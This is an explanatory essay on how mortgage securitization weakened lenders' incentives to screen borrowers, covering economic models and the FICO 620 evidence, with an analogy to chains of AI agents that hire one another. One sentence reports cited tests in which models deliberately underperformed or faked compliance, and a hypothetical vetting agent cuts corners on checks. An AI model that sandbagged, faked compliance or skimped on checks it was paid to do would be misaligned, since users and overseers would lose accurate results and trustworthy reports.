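# Mortgage Securitization, Lost Screening Incentives and What They Imply for Chains of AI Agents

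## How a mortgage reached an investor, and how AI agents hire one another

Mortgage securitization is the practice of pooling home loans and selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments. A bank that holds a loan until it is repaid takes the loss if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to check the borrower carefully. Under the originate-to-distribute model, a lender makes loans in order to sell them, and the loss falls on whoever owns the claims when a loan goes bad. Many economists think this arrangement weakened screening, the costly checking of borrowers before lending, in the years before the American financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, though they still disagree about how much. A similar chain is now forming among AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on a person's behalf and can hire other agents for parts of it. There too, the loss from poor checking may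 fall on someone many steps away from where the checking failed.

Subprime lending, meaning loans to people with poor credit histories, was the first part of the mortgage market to collapse. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, put it at $65 billion in 1995 and $500 billion in 2005. Lenders securitized less than 30 percent of it by value in 1995 and over 80 percent in 2006. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, give a higher total for 2005, $625 billion, and a lower share for 2006, about 75 percent. By either estimate, subprime lenders as a group kept no more than about a quarter of what they lent in 2006.

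### From the borrower to the bond

Ashcraft and Schuermann followed one pool of mortgages from end to end. It held 3,949 subprime loans worth $881 million. New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the country, made the loans in the spring of 2006. The average loan was $223,221, and the average borrower had a FICO score of 626. (FICO scores rank people by how likely they are to miss a payment or go bankrupt in the next two years. Nearly all fall between 500 and 800, and higher is safer.) More than half of the borrowers were refinancing a house they already owned.

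A $225,000 loan from this pool with a "2/28" interest rate has a fixed rate for two years and a rate tied to the market for the next twenty-eight. The monthly payment starts at about $1,700. Even if market rates never move, it rises to roughly $1,940 after two years and $2,140 six months later. A household that began by spending 40 percent of its income on the mortgage would then be spending 50 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann thought lenders probably made such loans because they expected the borrower to refinance before the payment rose.

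A broker often found the borrower, and earned a commission when the loan closed. Lenders could add to that commission. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade newsletter, reported that a Californian lender was offering rebates to brokers who talked borrowers into its option adjustable-rate loans, which let people pay less each month than the interest they owed. The broker dealt with the borrower directly and had the best chance of anyone to learn whether the income on the form was real, but owned no part of the loan after closing. Richard Bitner testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that 70 percent of the files brokers submitted contained false information. The figure is reported in *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015), a post critical of the Commission on the blog New Economic Perspectives. It is one man's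 testimony and can't be taken as the rate for the whole market.

New Century lent the money and collected fees at closing, then earned more when it sold the loan. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's example, a lender sells $100 million of loans for $102 million, which on this loan would be a gain of $4,500. New Century had the application and the credit report, and could have phoned the borrower's employer. Once it had sold the loan, it bore no loss from a default unless the loan breached one of the 26 representations and warranties (contractual statements about the loans) in the prospectus. In that case it generally had to buy the loan back, which it could do only if it had enough capital. According to the FCIC's *The Mortgage Machine*, Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told the Commission that a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold". The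 same chapter reports that Countrywide and Washington Mutual, two of the largest lenders, kept many of their option adjustable-rate loans because they found them so profitable, and lost heavily on them, which complicates the view that selling alone was to blame.

New Century did not take deposits, so it had to borrow to fund a mortgage between closing and sale. A warehouse bank lent it the money at interest and protected itself with a "haircut", lending perhaps $9 million against $10 million of mortgages. At that rate, New Century would have had about $22,500 of its own money at stake on this mortgage while it held the loan. The warehouse bank held the loans as collateral and could check them as it chose, and its exposure ended when New Century sold the pool and repaid the credit line. Some warehouse banks then bought the same loans themselves, according to the FCIC. The haircut could also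 ruin a lender quickly. New Century failed to meet a demand for more collateral on March 2, 2007, and filed for bankruptcy a month later.

A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought the pool and acted as sponsor, the firm that designs a securitization and sells the bonds. A sponsor earned fees from investors when the bonds sold, plus any premium they paid above face value. It was supposed to investigate the lender first, and it knew more about the loans than any later buyer. It might keep the riskiest slice of a deal, but by 2006 it could also hedge that slice with credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when mortgage bonds lose value. A US Senate subcommittee counted 93 mortgage securitizations and 27 deals built from such bonds at Goldman in 2006 and 2007, about $100 billion in all (*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2011).

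Goldman's subsidiary then sold the loans to a special-purpose vehicle, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, a legal shell whose only business was to own them and issue bonds against them. If New Century or Goldman went bankrupt, their creditors could not reach the loans. A 2006 *Mortgage Loan Purchase Agreement* for a different pool that New Century serviced has the same sequence of seller, purchaser and trust, with the trust issuing eighteen classes of certificates. Deutsche Bank, as trustee, represented the bondholders' interests for a fee. It received monthly reports on the loans but had no money at stake in them.

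The servicer, which was Ocwen from August 2006, collected the payments. Its fee was half a percent a year of the outstanding balance, about $1,125 on this loan, and it took the fee before investors were paid. It knew each month which borrowers had stopped paying. It owned the right to the fee but no share of the loan, and because the fee lasted as long as the loan, it had a reason to delay foreclosure whether or not delay suited the investors. Wells Fargo monitored Ocwen for a hundredth of a percent a year, about $88,000 across the pool.

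Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the bonds. The sponsor paid for the ratings, although investors relied on them, and deals of this broad type brought Moody's 44 percent of its revenue in one year of the boom. The agencies fed the pool's recorded characteristics into models, did only limited checking of the lender, and owned none of the bonds they rated. The final buyer was an investor such as a pension fund, which usually invested through an asset manager and judged that manager against its peers. Mortgage bonds paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, so a manager could outperform its peers by buying them. The investor now owned the risk that the borrower would default.

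Ashcraft and Schuermann trace the breakdown back from this last link. The first managers to buy had probably done their own checking, but others copied them to keep up and did not check for themselves. Because nobody later in the chain was looking closely, the sponsor had less reason to examine the lender, and the lender had less reason to examine the borrower. Eventually the rating agencies' opinion was the only limit on how loosely lenders could lend. Ashcraft and Schuermann offered this interpretation in early 2008, in a paper they labelled preliminary, and it does not settle how much each step contributed.

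### Pools, tranches and CDOs

Most of the bonds in a subprime deal had the top rating, AAA, though the loans behind them were risky. They could get that rating because other parts of the deal absorbed losses first. Suppose a trust owns 100 loans of $200,000 each, $20 million in all. It sells a senior tranche (a slice of the pool's payments) of $16 million and a mezzanine tranche of $3.6 million. The remaining $400,000 is the first-loss piece, which absorbs losses before any other part. Suppose also that each default costs the trust $80,000 after it sells the house.

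| Defaults out of 100 | Total loss | First-loss piece loses | Mezzanine loses | Senior loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $320,000 | $320,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | $1.6 million | $400,000 | $1.2 million | $0 |
| 60 | $4.8 million | $400,000 | $3.6 million | $800,000 |

Half of the borrowers can default before the senior holders lose any money. The New Century trust had the same design with seventeen classes. AAA-rated bonds made up 79 percent of it, and the first-loss piece made up 1.4 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann used the late payments visible by August 2007 to project losses of about 8.6 percent of the pool over its life, or about 17 percent on harsher assumptions. If we ignore the pool's surplus interest, which absorbs some losses first, the lower losses would wipe out every class up to and including one rated A-minus. The higher losses would reach the AA-plus bonds but not the AAA classes.

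The middle tranches were harder to sell, and many were sold to collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a vehicle that buys bonds, often the mezzanine slices of many mortgage pools, and divides their payments into tranches again. The FCIC credited it with transforming the mortgage market. Suppose a CDO buys the $3.6 million mezzanine slices of ten pools like the one above, $36 million in total, and issues a $27 million senior tranche and a $9 million junior tranche that absorbs losses first. If 20 borrowers default in each of five pools, the CDO loses $6 million and its senior holders lose nothing. If 20 default in each of the ten pools, it loses $12 million and its senior holders lose $3 million, even though the senior holders of every underlying pool lose nothing. The senior tranche's top rating therefore depended on the assumption that the pools would not go bad together.

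The people who assembled CDOs earned fees for choosing and placing the bonds, and they worked from bond-level data, which put them a step further from the borrowers. Sometimes they knew the quality was poor. The Senate subcommittee describes Gemstone 7, a $1.1 billion CDO that Deutsche Bank marketed in early 2007. Nearly a third of its assets came from three lenders known in the industry for poor loans, including New Century. Deutsche Bank's head CDO trader thought the bonds were likely to lose value but did not object to including them. The top tranches still got AAA ratings.

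### Hard and soft information

A CDO buyer could learn mostly hard information about our borrower, meaning facts that someone can record and others can check at a distance, such as a credit score of 626 or the ratio of the loan to the house's appraised value. Soft information is difficult to record or verify. For example, a loan officer who talks to two applicants with the same score may think that one has a steady job and the other relies on overtime that will end by Christmas. Keys and colleagues use the stability of future income as their example, and point out that collecting soft information takes effort that a later buyer cannot observe.

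That unobservable effort creates moral hazard, which is taking less care because someone else bears the loss and cannot see the care taken. A loan officer who skips the call to the employer saves an hour, and if the borrower defaults after the sale, the bondholders bear the loss. Adverse selection occurs when a seller who knows more than the buyer passes on the worse items, and it can happen even when the seller is careful. For example, a lender might call every applicant's employer, keep the loans to people with steady jobs, and sell the ones that depend on overtime. The buyer is then worse off because the lender screened well. Economists who defended securitization expected the lender's reputation, its regulators or the risk it still carried to limit moral hazard, and Keys and colleagues treated this as an empirical question.

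### A chain of AI agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind use "delegation" to mean splitting a job into parts, handing over authority and responsibility, and making someone accountable for the result. They write that an AI agent that receives a task may have to choose between doing the work itself, passing it to a sub-agent whose abilities it has on record, using an outside agent it has come to trust, or trying one it has never dealt with.

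Suppose a baker asks an AI assistant to find a cheaper flour supplier and place a first order. The assistant hires a purchasing agent run by another company. The purchasing agent finds three mills and hires a vetting agent from a third company to check them. The vetting agent looks up each mill's registration and food-safety certificate and reads some customer reviews. It could also ask for trade references or order a test sack, but that would take time and money, and its operator earns the same small fee for each report. It gives one mill a score of 87 out of 100. The purchasing agent forwards the score with a recommendation, its operator takes a commission on the order, and the assistant pays an $8,000 deposit. If the mill does not exist, the baker loses the deposit.

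Tomašev and colleagues worry about this lengthening, where A hires B and B hires C. An agent will usually carry out any request that does not trigger one of its safety rules, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the chain, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". They take the idea from theories of human organizations, in which subordinates follow orders within a certain range without thinking. Their warning is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

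| | Subprime loan, 2006 | The baker's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs checking | The borrower | The mill |
| Who is best placed to check | Broker and lender | Vetting agent |
| What reaches the far end | Credit score, loan-to-value ratio, bond rating | A score of 87 |
| When the checker gets paid | At closing and on sale | On delivering the report |
| Who bears the loss | Investors, lowest tranche first | The baker |

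The comparison is inexact in places. A lender sold an asset and could in principle have kept a share of it, while the vetting agent sells a service and has no share to keep. Motives also differ. Brokers wanted commissions, whereas Tomašev and colleagues argue that most AI agents today have no hidden aims that conflict with their users' instructions. They do cite controlled tests in which models deliberately underperformed or faked compliance, and they expect the situation to change once agents act for many owners with unknown objectives. The company that runs an agent still has costs to cut and fees to earn, much as New Century did.

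The question is which of the mechanisms that weakened checking in mortgage lending would recur when AI agents hire one another to buy, sell or vet on someone's behalf. A related practical question is whether the remedies tried in lending, such as making sellers keep part of the risk or buy back bad loans, would work in a chain like the baker's.

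## Economic models of why selling a loan weakens the incentive to check it

Suppose a lender can check an applicant properly at a cost of c. The check lowers the chance of a bad loan by d, and a bad loan loses an amount R. The lender plans to sell most of the loan and keep a share a. It pays for the whole check but avoids only its own share of the loss, so checking pays only if

a × d × R ≥ c

which means that a must be at least c / (d × R).

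Suppose a loan of 100 loses everything on default and checking an applicant costs 1. Of all applicants, 12.5 percent would default, and the check catches 80 percent of them. This cuts the chance of a bad loan from 12.5 percent to 2.5 percent, so d is 10 points and each check prevents an expected loss of 10. A lender that keeps the whole loan will check. One that keeps 10 percent breaks even on the check, and one that keeps 5 percent would spend 1 to save 0.50, so it skips the check.

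The share the lender has to keep depends on R, which depends on house prices. If the lender can recover 80 by selling the house, R falls to 20, the check saves only 2, and the lender has to keep half of the loan. If it can recover more than 90, the check saves less than the 1 it costs, even for a lender that keeps the whole loan. This may partly explain why Countrywide and Washington Mutual made such poor option adjustable-rate loans for their own books while prices were rising.

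Investors who understand the condition will assume that a lender that sells everything doesn't check applications, and they will pay accordingly. If the lender keeps its 100 whenever it turns someone down, it can expect to end up with 97.5 per application if it checks and 87.5 if it doesn't. It would spend 1 on checking to earn the extra 10 if it could prove to investors that it had checked. In this simple version, the lender bears the cost of its own bad incentives, so it should want to keep a share voluntarily. Investors end up with the loss only if they overestimated how much the lender was checking.

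Lenders can usually vary how carefully they check loans. Fender and Mitchell (2009), in *Incentives and Tranche Retention in Securitisation*, let the lender choose any level of screening, with each further improvement costing more than the last. A lender that sells the entire pool does no screening, and one that keeps a proportional share always does less than one that keeps the whole pool, however large the share. Suppose that the first one-point cut in the default rate costs 0.1 per loan, the second 0.2, the third 0.3 and so on, while each point saves 1. A lender that keeps the whole loan cuts the rate by ten points, one that keeps half cuts it by five, and one that keeps a tenth cuts it by one. The 10 percent threshold above therefore depends on treating the check as yes-or-no, and a real lender's care would probably fall gradually as it sold more.

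### Why banks could sell loans at all

Economists first worked on this problem when American banks began selling business loans in the 1980s. The amount outstanding rose from $26.7 billion in 1983 to a peak of $290.9 billion in 1989. This was puzzling because the standard explanation for why banks exist was that they evaluate and monitor borrowers in ways outsiders can't observe, and do so because they keep the loans.

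Pennacchi (1988), in *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital*, explained that banks sell loans to avoid the cost of holding reserves and capital against loans they fund with deposits. But a bank that has sold a loan has less reason to monitor the borrower, and this moral hazard limits how much it can sell. The bank has to weigh cheaper funding against the lower price buyers pay when they expect less monitoring.

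In the model in Gorton and Pennacchi's *Banks and Loan Sales* (1990), buyers can't see whether the bank monitors a loan it sells. The paper adds a second way to leave some of the default risk with the bank. Besides keeping part of the loan, the bank can let buyers understand that it will take the loan back if it deteriorates. This guarantee had to be unspoken because regulators did not let a bank take a loan off its balance sheet if the contract included one.

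Gorton and Pennacchi had records of 872 loan sales by one large bank in 1987 and 1988. The bank tended to keep more of longer loans, about 4.5 percentage points more for each extra month of maturity, even though no contract required it to keep anything. That fits the theory, since longer loans need more monitoring, but maturity and credit rating together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the share it kept. The first test for unspoken guarantees also gave weak evidence. If buyers relied on the bank to take back bad loans, they should have demanded a higher yield when the bank itself looked likelier to fail, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Buyers also accepted lower yields when the bank sold a larger share of a loan, which Gorton and Pennacchi thought might be because it sold larger shares of its safer loans. The loans were short-term loans to businesses,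 sold mostly to other banks that understood this kind of lending, so the results may not carry over to thirty-year mortgages.

Holmström and Tirole (1997) build a model of a whole credit market around the same inequality. A monitor, such as a bank, will monitor a project only if it earns at least c/d when the project succeeds, and it has to put in its own capital to justify that reward. The amount of monitoring therefore depends on how much capital monitors have. Firms with plenty of their own money can borrow directly from investors, firms with less need a monitor, and firms with very little get no credit. When banks lose capital, the weakest firms lose their loans first. By the same logic, a thinly capitalized mortgage lender such as New Century might have been unable to keep a large enough share of its loans even if investors had asked it to.

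### Several checkers and one loss

The condition is harder to meet when different parties along a chain do the checking. Suppose the same 10 points of avoidable defaults come from separate problems, such as borrowers inventing their income or houses being worth less than their appraisals. A different party has to look for each problem, and each check costs 1.

| Separate checks | Defaults each one prevents | Share each party must keep | Shares added up |
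|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5 points | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 3.3 points | 30% | 90% |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 40% | 160% |

All four checks in the last row are worth making, because together they cost 4 and save 10. But the parties would have to keep 160 percent of the loan between them, which is impossible. Even with three checks they would have to keep 90 percent, leaving only 10 percent to sell. Cheap checks that prevent a lot of defaults would leave room for more parties, but the total share they must keep would still rise with the square of the number of links.

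Holmström had already proved a more general result in 1982, in a paper on moral hazard in teams. If the members of a team divide everything they produce, and nobody can see who did what, then no way of dividing it makes every member work as hard as would be best for the team. Each member does all of their own extra work but shares the benefit with the others. An outsider can fix this by penalizing every member when the team falls short, with penalties that add up to more than the loss. In the four-check example, each party could forfeit 40 when a loan of 100 defaults. But if investors receive the total of 160, they do better when the loan defaults than when it is repaid, so they may be too quick to declare a default. Each party must also have 40 to forfeit.

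Overlapping checks raise a different problem because the second checker needs to keep a larger share of the loan. Suppose the lender has already made its check, and the sponsor can make a second, independent check that also catches 80 percent of the remaining bad loans. Only 2.5 percent of the loans are still bad, so the second check lowers the default rate by 2 points. It saves 2 and still costs 1, so it is worth making. But the sponsor would have to keep 50 percent of the loan to have enough incentive to make it, five times the share the lender needed for the same work.

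Having two parties who could check a loan also invites free-riding. Suppose the lender and the sponsor each keep 12 percent, which is enough to make either of them check if it is the only one who can. A party that expects the other to check would save only 0.24 by checking too, at a cost of 1, so it doesn't. If they can agree on who does the work, one always checks and the other never does. If each has to decide without knowing what the other does, in equilibrium each checks about 21 percent of loans, and about 63 percent go unchecked. A single party with 12 percent would have checked them all, so having two parties with money at stake can lead to less checking than having one.

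The second check is worth 2 points only if it is independent of the first. If the sponsor looks at the same credit score and stated income as the lender, it will make the same mistakes, so d is close to zero and no share is large enough to justify the check.

### Keeping a share to show that the loans are good

The models so far concern the lender's effort. Keeping a share can also reduce adverse selection by signaling what the lender knows. In Leland and Pyle (1977), which started this line of work, someone selling part of a venture can show that it is good by keeping a stake, because keeping a stake in a bad one is expensive.

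Suppose careful lenders have loans worth 97.5 each, careless lenders have loans worth 87.5, and buyers can't tell them apart. Every lender wants cash now, so it values a dollar it will collect later at only 90 cents. A careless lender could copy a careful one by keeping the same share of each loan and selling the rest at 97.5. The careful lender has to keep at least 53 percent to make this unprofitable. At that share, the careless lender gets 87.5 per loan whether it copies or not, and the careful one gets 92.3. That is more than the 87.5 it would get if buyers took it for careless, but 5.2 less than it would get if they could tell the two apart.

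The lender can get the same result at lower cost by choosing carefully what to sell. DeMarzo and Duffie (1999) studied an institution that needs cash and has private information about what its assets will pay. Under fairly general technical conditions, it does best to sell ordinary debt and keep what is left over. In the example, the lender would pool its loans and sell a claim to the first 87.5 per loan. That claim pays in full with either kind of lender, so buyers don't need to know which kind they have. The careful lender keeps the remainder, which will pay 10 but is worth 9 to it today, so it ends up with 96.5 and now loses 1 per loan. This is one reason to expect securitizations to have safe senior tranches and an issuer that keeps the first-loss piece.

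All of this requires that buyers can see how much the seller has kept, that the seller can't secretly get rid of it later, and that the seller can choose how much to keep. Cheng (2023), in *Mandatory Retention Rules and Bank Risk*, reviews an argument by Guo and Wu that a compulsory share can make adverse selection worse, because a seller that must keep a share can no longer signal the quality of its loans by keeping it. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi reply that sellers can still signal through the kind of share they keep.

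*Skin in the Game and Moral Hazard* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2014) combines the two problems. In its model, originators first decide how much effort to put into the loans, and then know more than investors when they sell. Without regulation, originators with good loans may signal their quality by keeping a junior piece, or all originators may keep very little if raising cash is valuable and market prices are already informative. They put in less effort than would be best in both cases, so there is still a case for regulation even when originators can signal.

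### First-loss pieces and proportional shares

Keeping the first-loss piece gives a lender a strong incentive to prevent defaults when it expects few of them, but that incentive can disappear when it expects many. In the trust of 100 loans described earlier, this small piece absorbs all the losses from the first five defaults. A lender that expects three or four defaults therefore gains by preventing one. A lender that expects twenty gains nothing by reducing the number to twelve, because it loses the whole piece in both cases.

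Fender and Mitchell analysed this with good and bad borrowers and two possible states of the economy. In their baseline example, 40 percent of applicants are bad and there is a 50 percent chance of a downturn. In good times, good borrowers never default and only 5 percent of bad ones do, so screening hardly matters. In a downturn, all the bad borrowers and 5 percent of the good ones default, so an unscreened pool would lose 43 percent of its loans. A lender that keeps a 15 percent first-loss piece would have to replace about 30 of the 40 bad borrowers in every hundred with good ones before its piece was worth anything in a downturn. If that is too expensive, the lender's only reason to screen is the small gain in good times.

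The table uses their formulas and these numbers to calculate the lender's benefit from a little more screening, as a percentage of what that benefit would be if it kept the whole pool.

| What the lender keeps | What happens in a downturn | Benefit from more screening |
|---|---|---|
| First-loss piece, 15% | Losses stop before using it up | 100% |
| First-loss piece, 15% | Losses wipe it out | 5% |
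| Proportional share, 15% | It loses its share | 15% |
| Mezzanine tranche, 15% | Losses stop partway through it | 95% |
| Mezzanine tranche, 15% | Losses wipe it out | 0% |

A proportional share of just over 5 percent would therefore do better than a 15 percent first-loss piece that a downturn wipes out. The advantage shrinks if downturns are rarer. With a one-in-four chance of a downturn, the proportional share needed rises to between 13 and 14 percent. Under the baseline numbers, a downturn always wipes out a first-loss piece of 5 percent or less and never wipes out one of 43 percent or more. Fender and Mitchell call the first-loss piece a good "fair weather" device, but the lender's care is worth most in a downturn.

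The mezzanine result is surprising but fragile, because it depends on losses landing inside one particular slice, and nobody designing a deal can be sure of that in advance. The broader argument is more robust. An earlier model by Innes (1990) implied that the person making the effort should always hold the riskiest claim, on the assumption that a good result is stronger evidence of hard work than a poor one. Fender and Mitchell drop that assumption because a careless lender's loans can perform better in a rising market than a careful lender's loans do in a falling one. That seems true of mortgages, since house prices affect the whole pool at once.

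Fender and Mitchell also asked what a lender would choose to keep. Selling more of the pool frees up capital and lets the lender report fees immediately instead of over the life of the loans. If their bonuses depend on this year's profit, managers may prefer to keep a thin piece or none, even though investors then pay less for the pool. A lender left to choose may therefore screen too little, which is Fender and Mitchell's argument for regulation.

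Requiring a bank to keep a larger share of what it sells can also lead it to take more risk. In Cheng's model, a bank first picks between a sound project and a gamble that pays more if it succeeds, then sells part of the project it picked, and then decides whether to monitor it. The bank monitors more when it must keep a larger share. But keeping assets on the balance sheet is costly, and the bank's creditors bear some of the loss if the bank fails, so beyond a certain share it becomes more likely to choose the gamble. Making the bank keep a first-loss piece has the same effect as raising a proportional share, because the bank monitors more but turns to the gamble at a smaller share. American law later set the share at 5 percent, which would be too little for the lender described at the start of this section.

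### Paying the lender later

Investors can make the lender wait for its money instead of making it keep part of the loans. *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard* (Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi 2009, published in a journal in 2012) looks for the cheapest contract that makes a lender screen, allowing any schedule of payments that depends on when loans default. In the model, the lender either screens the whole pool or doesn't, investors can't see which, and the lender is more impatient for cash than they are. Loans default at random, at a low rate if the lender screened and a high rate if it didn't.

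The best contract turns out to be very simple. Investors take all the loans at the start and pay nothing. If no loan defaults before a set date, they make a single payment on that date. If even one defaults, the lender gets nothing. The waiting time is

t = ln((A + C) / A) / (N × (h − l))

where C is the cost of screening the pool, A is the profit the lender expects after that cost, N is the number of loans, and h and l are the yearly default rates without and with screening.

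Suppose that C and A are both 1, there are 100 loans, and the default rate is 1.5 percent a year without screening and 0.5 percent with it. Then t is 0.69 years, so the lender's exposure ends after a little over eight months, even though the loans might last thirty years. A lender that screened has a 71 percent chance of getting through that period without a default, and one that didn't has a 35 percent chance. With a discount rate of 6 percent a year, the payment comes to about 2.95. After discounting, the lender that screened expects to receive 2 and has spent 1, while the one that didn't expects 1 and has spent nothing. Both net 1, so screening is just worthwhile.

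The wait is so short because the loans are pooled. With a single loan the formula gives 69 years, since one year without a default is very weak evidence of how carefully the lender made the loan. A hundred loans from the same lender provide evidence a hundred times faster. This benefit of pooling does not depend on spreading risk.

Hartman-Glaser and colleagues also compared this contract with the usual contracts. Keeping a proportional share of the pool was much less efficient, because the lender gets its money slowly over the life of the mortgages. Keeping a first-loss piece was almost as good as their contract, and in one of the less favourable cases the difference was a little more than 0.12 percent of the lender's value. They concluded that a first-loss piece should have a short life.

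However, the model makes strong assumptions. It treats defaults as independent once the lender has chosen its effort, which rules out a fall in house prices causing many loans to default together, and it assumes the default rate is the same from the first day. Applied literally to the 3,949 loans in the New Century pool, with the same default rates, the formula gives a waiting period of about six days, which is too short to learn much about a mortgage. Many subprime loans also had payments that jumped after two years, so the defaults most likely to expose poor screening would have come after the lender had been paid. A longer wait would include these defaults, but it would also mix the lender's mistakes with the effects of later changes in house prices.

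### Reputation, audits and contracts

Many people in the industry thought lenders didn't need to keep a share of their loans, because a lender that sold bad loans would lose its customers. Winton and Yerramilli, in *Monitoring in Originate-to-Distribute Lending*, modelled when the fear of losing customers would be enough. In their model, a bank makes new loans every period and can sell them all. Investors can't see whether it monitored the loans, but they can see its past defaults, and they pay less for loans from a bank with a poor record. The bank monitors if the future profit it would risk by not monitoring exceeds what it would save now.

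A lender that makes 1,000 loans a year might save 1 on each by not checking them. If its reputation is worth 10,000 in future profits, and skipping the checks raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 2,000. That exceeds the saving of 1,000, so the lender checks. If demand triples for a year, the saving rises to 3,000, but the expected loss stays at about 2,000 because business will return to normal afterwards. The lender then stops checking. This example illustrates Winton and Yerramilli's result for booms. They also find that banks with poor records stop checking first, because they have less reputation to lose.

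Outcomes improve if banks can commit to keeping part of their loans. In the best outcome of the model, all banks monitor, and those with poor records keep a larger share to make up for it. That outcome isn't possible when loans are very likely to default or lose a lot when they do, and banks with poor records may then keep nothing and monitor nothing. If a bank can secretly resell the share it kept, investors will assume from the start that it will, so reputation is its only remaining incentive to monitor.

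A 2017 model by Hartman-Glaser, which Winton and Yerramilli describe, is less encouraging about good reputations. Some lenders in it are honest by nature and others only pretend to be. The better a lender's reputation, the less it has to keep when it claims that a loan is good, and the more often a pretender lies. The two models disagree because lenders in this one can profit by exploiting a good reputation as well as by protecting it. Neither model completely explains the subprime boom. Winton and Yerramilli note that investors in their model know that weak lenders will cut corners in a boom, whereas many real investors apparently didn't. Fender and Mitchell cite a case study of New Century as evidence that reputation doesn't always discipline a lender.

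Audits instead make the check visible to the buyer. If a buyer audits 5 percent of the files and charges a penalty for each missing check, a penalty of 20 is enough to make a check costing 1 worthwhile. Gorton and Pennacchi thought audits of some kind might explain the loan sales of the 1980s, since most buyers were banks and knew how to judge lending. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, controlled lenders to some extent through underwriting guidelines, software and monitoring.

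But someone also has to pay for audits. A buyer the size of Fannie Mae gets most of the benefit of its own audits, while an investor who owns 1 percent of a pool gets 1 percent of the benefit and has good reason to leave the job to others. Audits also only work on things that leave a trace, so an auditor can see whether the lender filed a payslip but not whether the loan officer believed it.

A duty to buy back loans that breach the contract, like New Century's, can also replace retention. Some deals also required lenders to buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale, which is a rough version of delayed payment. If the lender expects to pay for a fraction p of its bad loans, p takes the place of a in the condition at the start of this section. In that example, a lender that expects to take back one bad loan in twenty won't check, just like one that kept 5 percent. To reach 10 percent,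 investors must find the breach, prove it and collect the money for at least one bad loan in ten.

The lender also needs enough money to pay the claims. Claims arrive together when house prices fall, and a lender with little capital can go bankrupt after paying only some of them. If, when it makes the loans, it expects to go bankrupt in any downturn bad enough to produce a lot of claims, the contract gives it no more reason to prepare for one than keeping a thin first-loss piece would.

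## Loans just above and just below a credit score of 620

In the models, a lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower. Measuring how much American lenders cut back on these checks is harder. Securitization and subprime defaults both rose before 2007, but house prices and the types of loan on offer were changing at the same time. Comparing sold loans with kept ones could also mislead, because lenders may have chosen which to sell. An ideal test would take pairs of identical applicants, randomly make one loan in each pair easier to sell, and see which borrower the lender checked more carefully.

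Keys and colleagues thought that a habit of subprime investors came close to this. They argued that investors were much more willing to buy a loan if the borrower's FICO score was at least 620, although a borrower with 619 is practically the same risk. If lenders checked borrowers at 620 less carefully than those at 619, the likely reason was that loans at 620 were easier to sell. The study appeared in a journal in 2010, and other economists soon built on its method. Bubb and Kaufman had begun to dispute it in 2009.

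### Comparing borrowers on either side of a cutoff

The method is a regression discontinuity design, which compares people who fall just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose a state gives a scholarship to every student who scores 80 or more on a test. Students who score 79 are much like those who score 80, so which of them get the money is a matter of luck. If the students who scored 80 are far more likely to finish college, the scholarship is probably the reason.

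A researcher first calculates the average outcome at each score. She then fits one smooth curve to the points below the cutoff and another to the points above it, and measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. The curves account for the fact that the outcome may change with the score anyway. For example, suppose the default rate is 8 percent at 619 and falls by 0.1 percentage points for each extra FICO point. The left-hand curve then predicts 7.9 percent at 620. If the actual rate there is 10 percent, the gap is 2.1 percentage points. This estimate applies only to borrowers close to 620, not to those at 560 or 740.

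The 620 cutoff dates from the mid-1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cautioned lenders about borrowers with lower scores. By 2001, investment banks and hedge funds had taken over the securitization of subprime loans. Keys and colleagues argued that these investors kept using the cutoff. The rating agencies Fitch and Standard & Poor's had used it to estimate default rates, and it appeared in nearly all the lending guidelines that Keys and colleagues collected from large subprime lenders.

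### More loans and more defaults

The main database covered over 90 percent of securitized subprime loans, but no loans that lenders had kept. Keys and colleagues concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income and sometimes no proof of assets. Lenders had the most room to collect soft information on these loans. The sample had just under 1.1 million of them, all for buying a home, from 2001 to 2006.

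In the December 2008 draft, the number of low-documentation loans roughly doubles at 620. In 2006 the jump was about 1,700 loans, when there were about 900 loans at each score on average. The distribution of people's scores can't explain the jump, because FICO scores are spread smoothly across the population.

Loans just above the cutoff also defaulted more often than loans just below it. Keys and colleagues counted a loan as in default if payments were 60 days late, if it was in foreclosure or if the lender had taken the house. Among loans made in 2005, the default rate jumped by 2.3 percentage points at 620, compared with an average of 7.8 percent across all scores. For 2006 loans the jump was 4.4 points, compared with an average of 15.5 percent. The jump was smaller in the early years, and for 2001 it was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate estimate that compared scores of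 615 to 619 with scores of 620 to 624 and controlled for loan terms, defaults within two years were 10 to 25 percent higher above the cutoff. With an average default rate of about 5 percent, that is a difference of roughly half a point to one point.

They repeated the comparison at every other score, as if each were the cutoff, and 620 stood out. They also looked for other explanations. Interest rates, down payments and average incomes in the borrowers' neighbourhoods were nearly the same on both sides of 620. To check whether lenders had kept the better loans and sold the worse ones, they looked separately at independent lenders, which had no deposits and sold almost all their loans. Loans just below 620 from those lenders were still about 15 percent less likely to default after a year than loans just above it.

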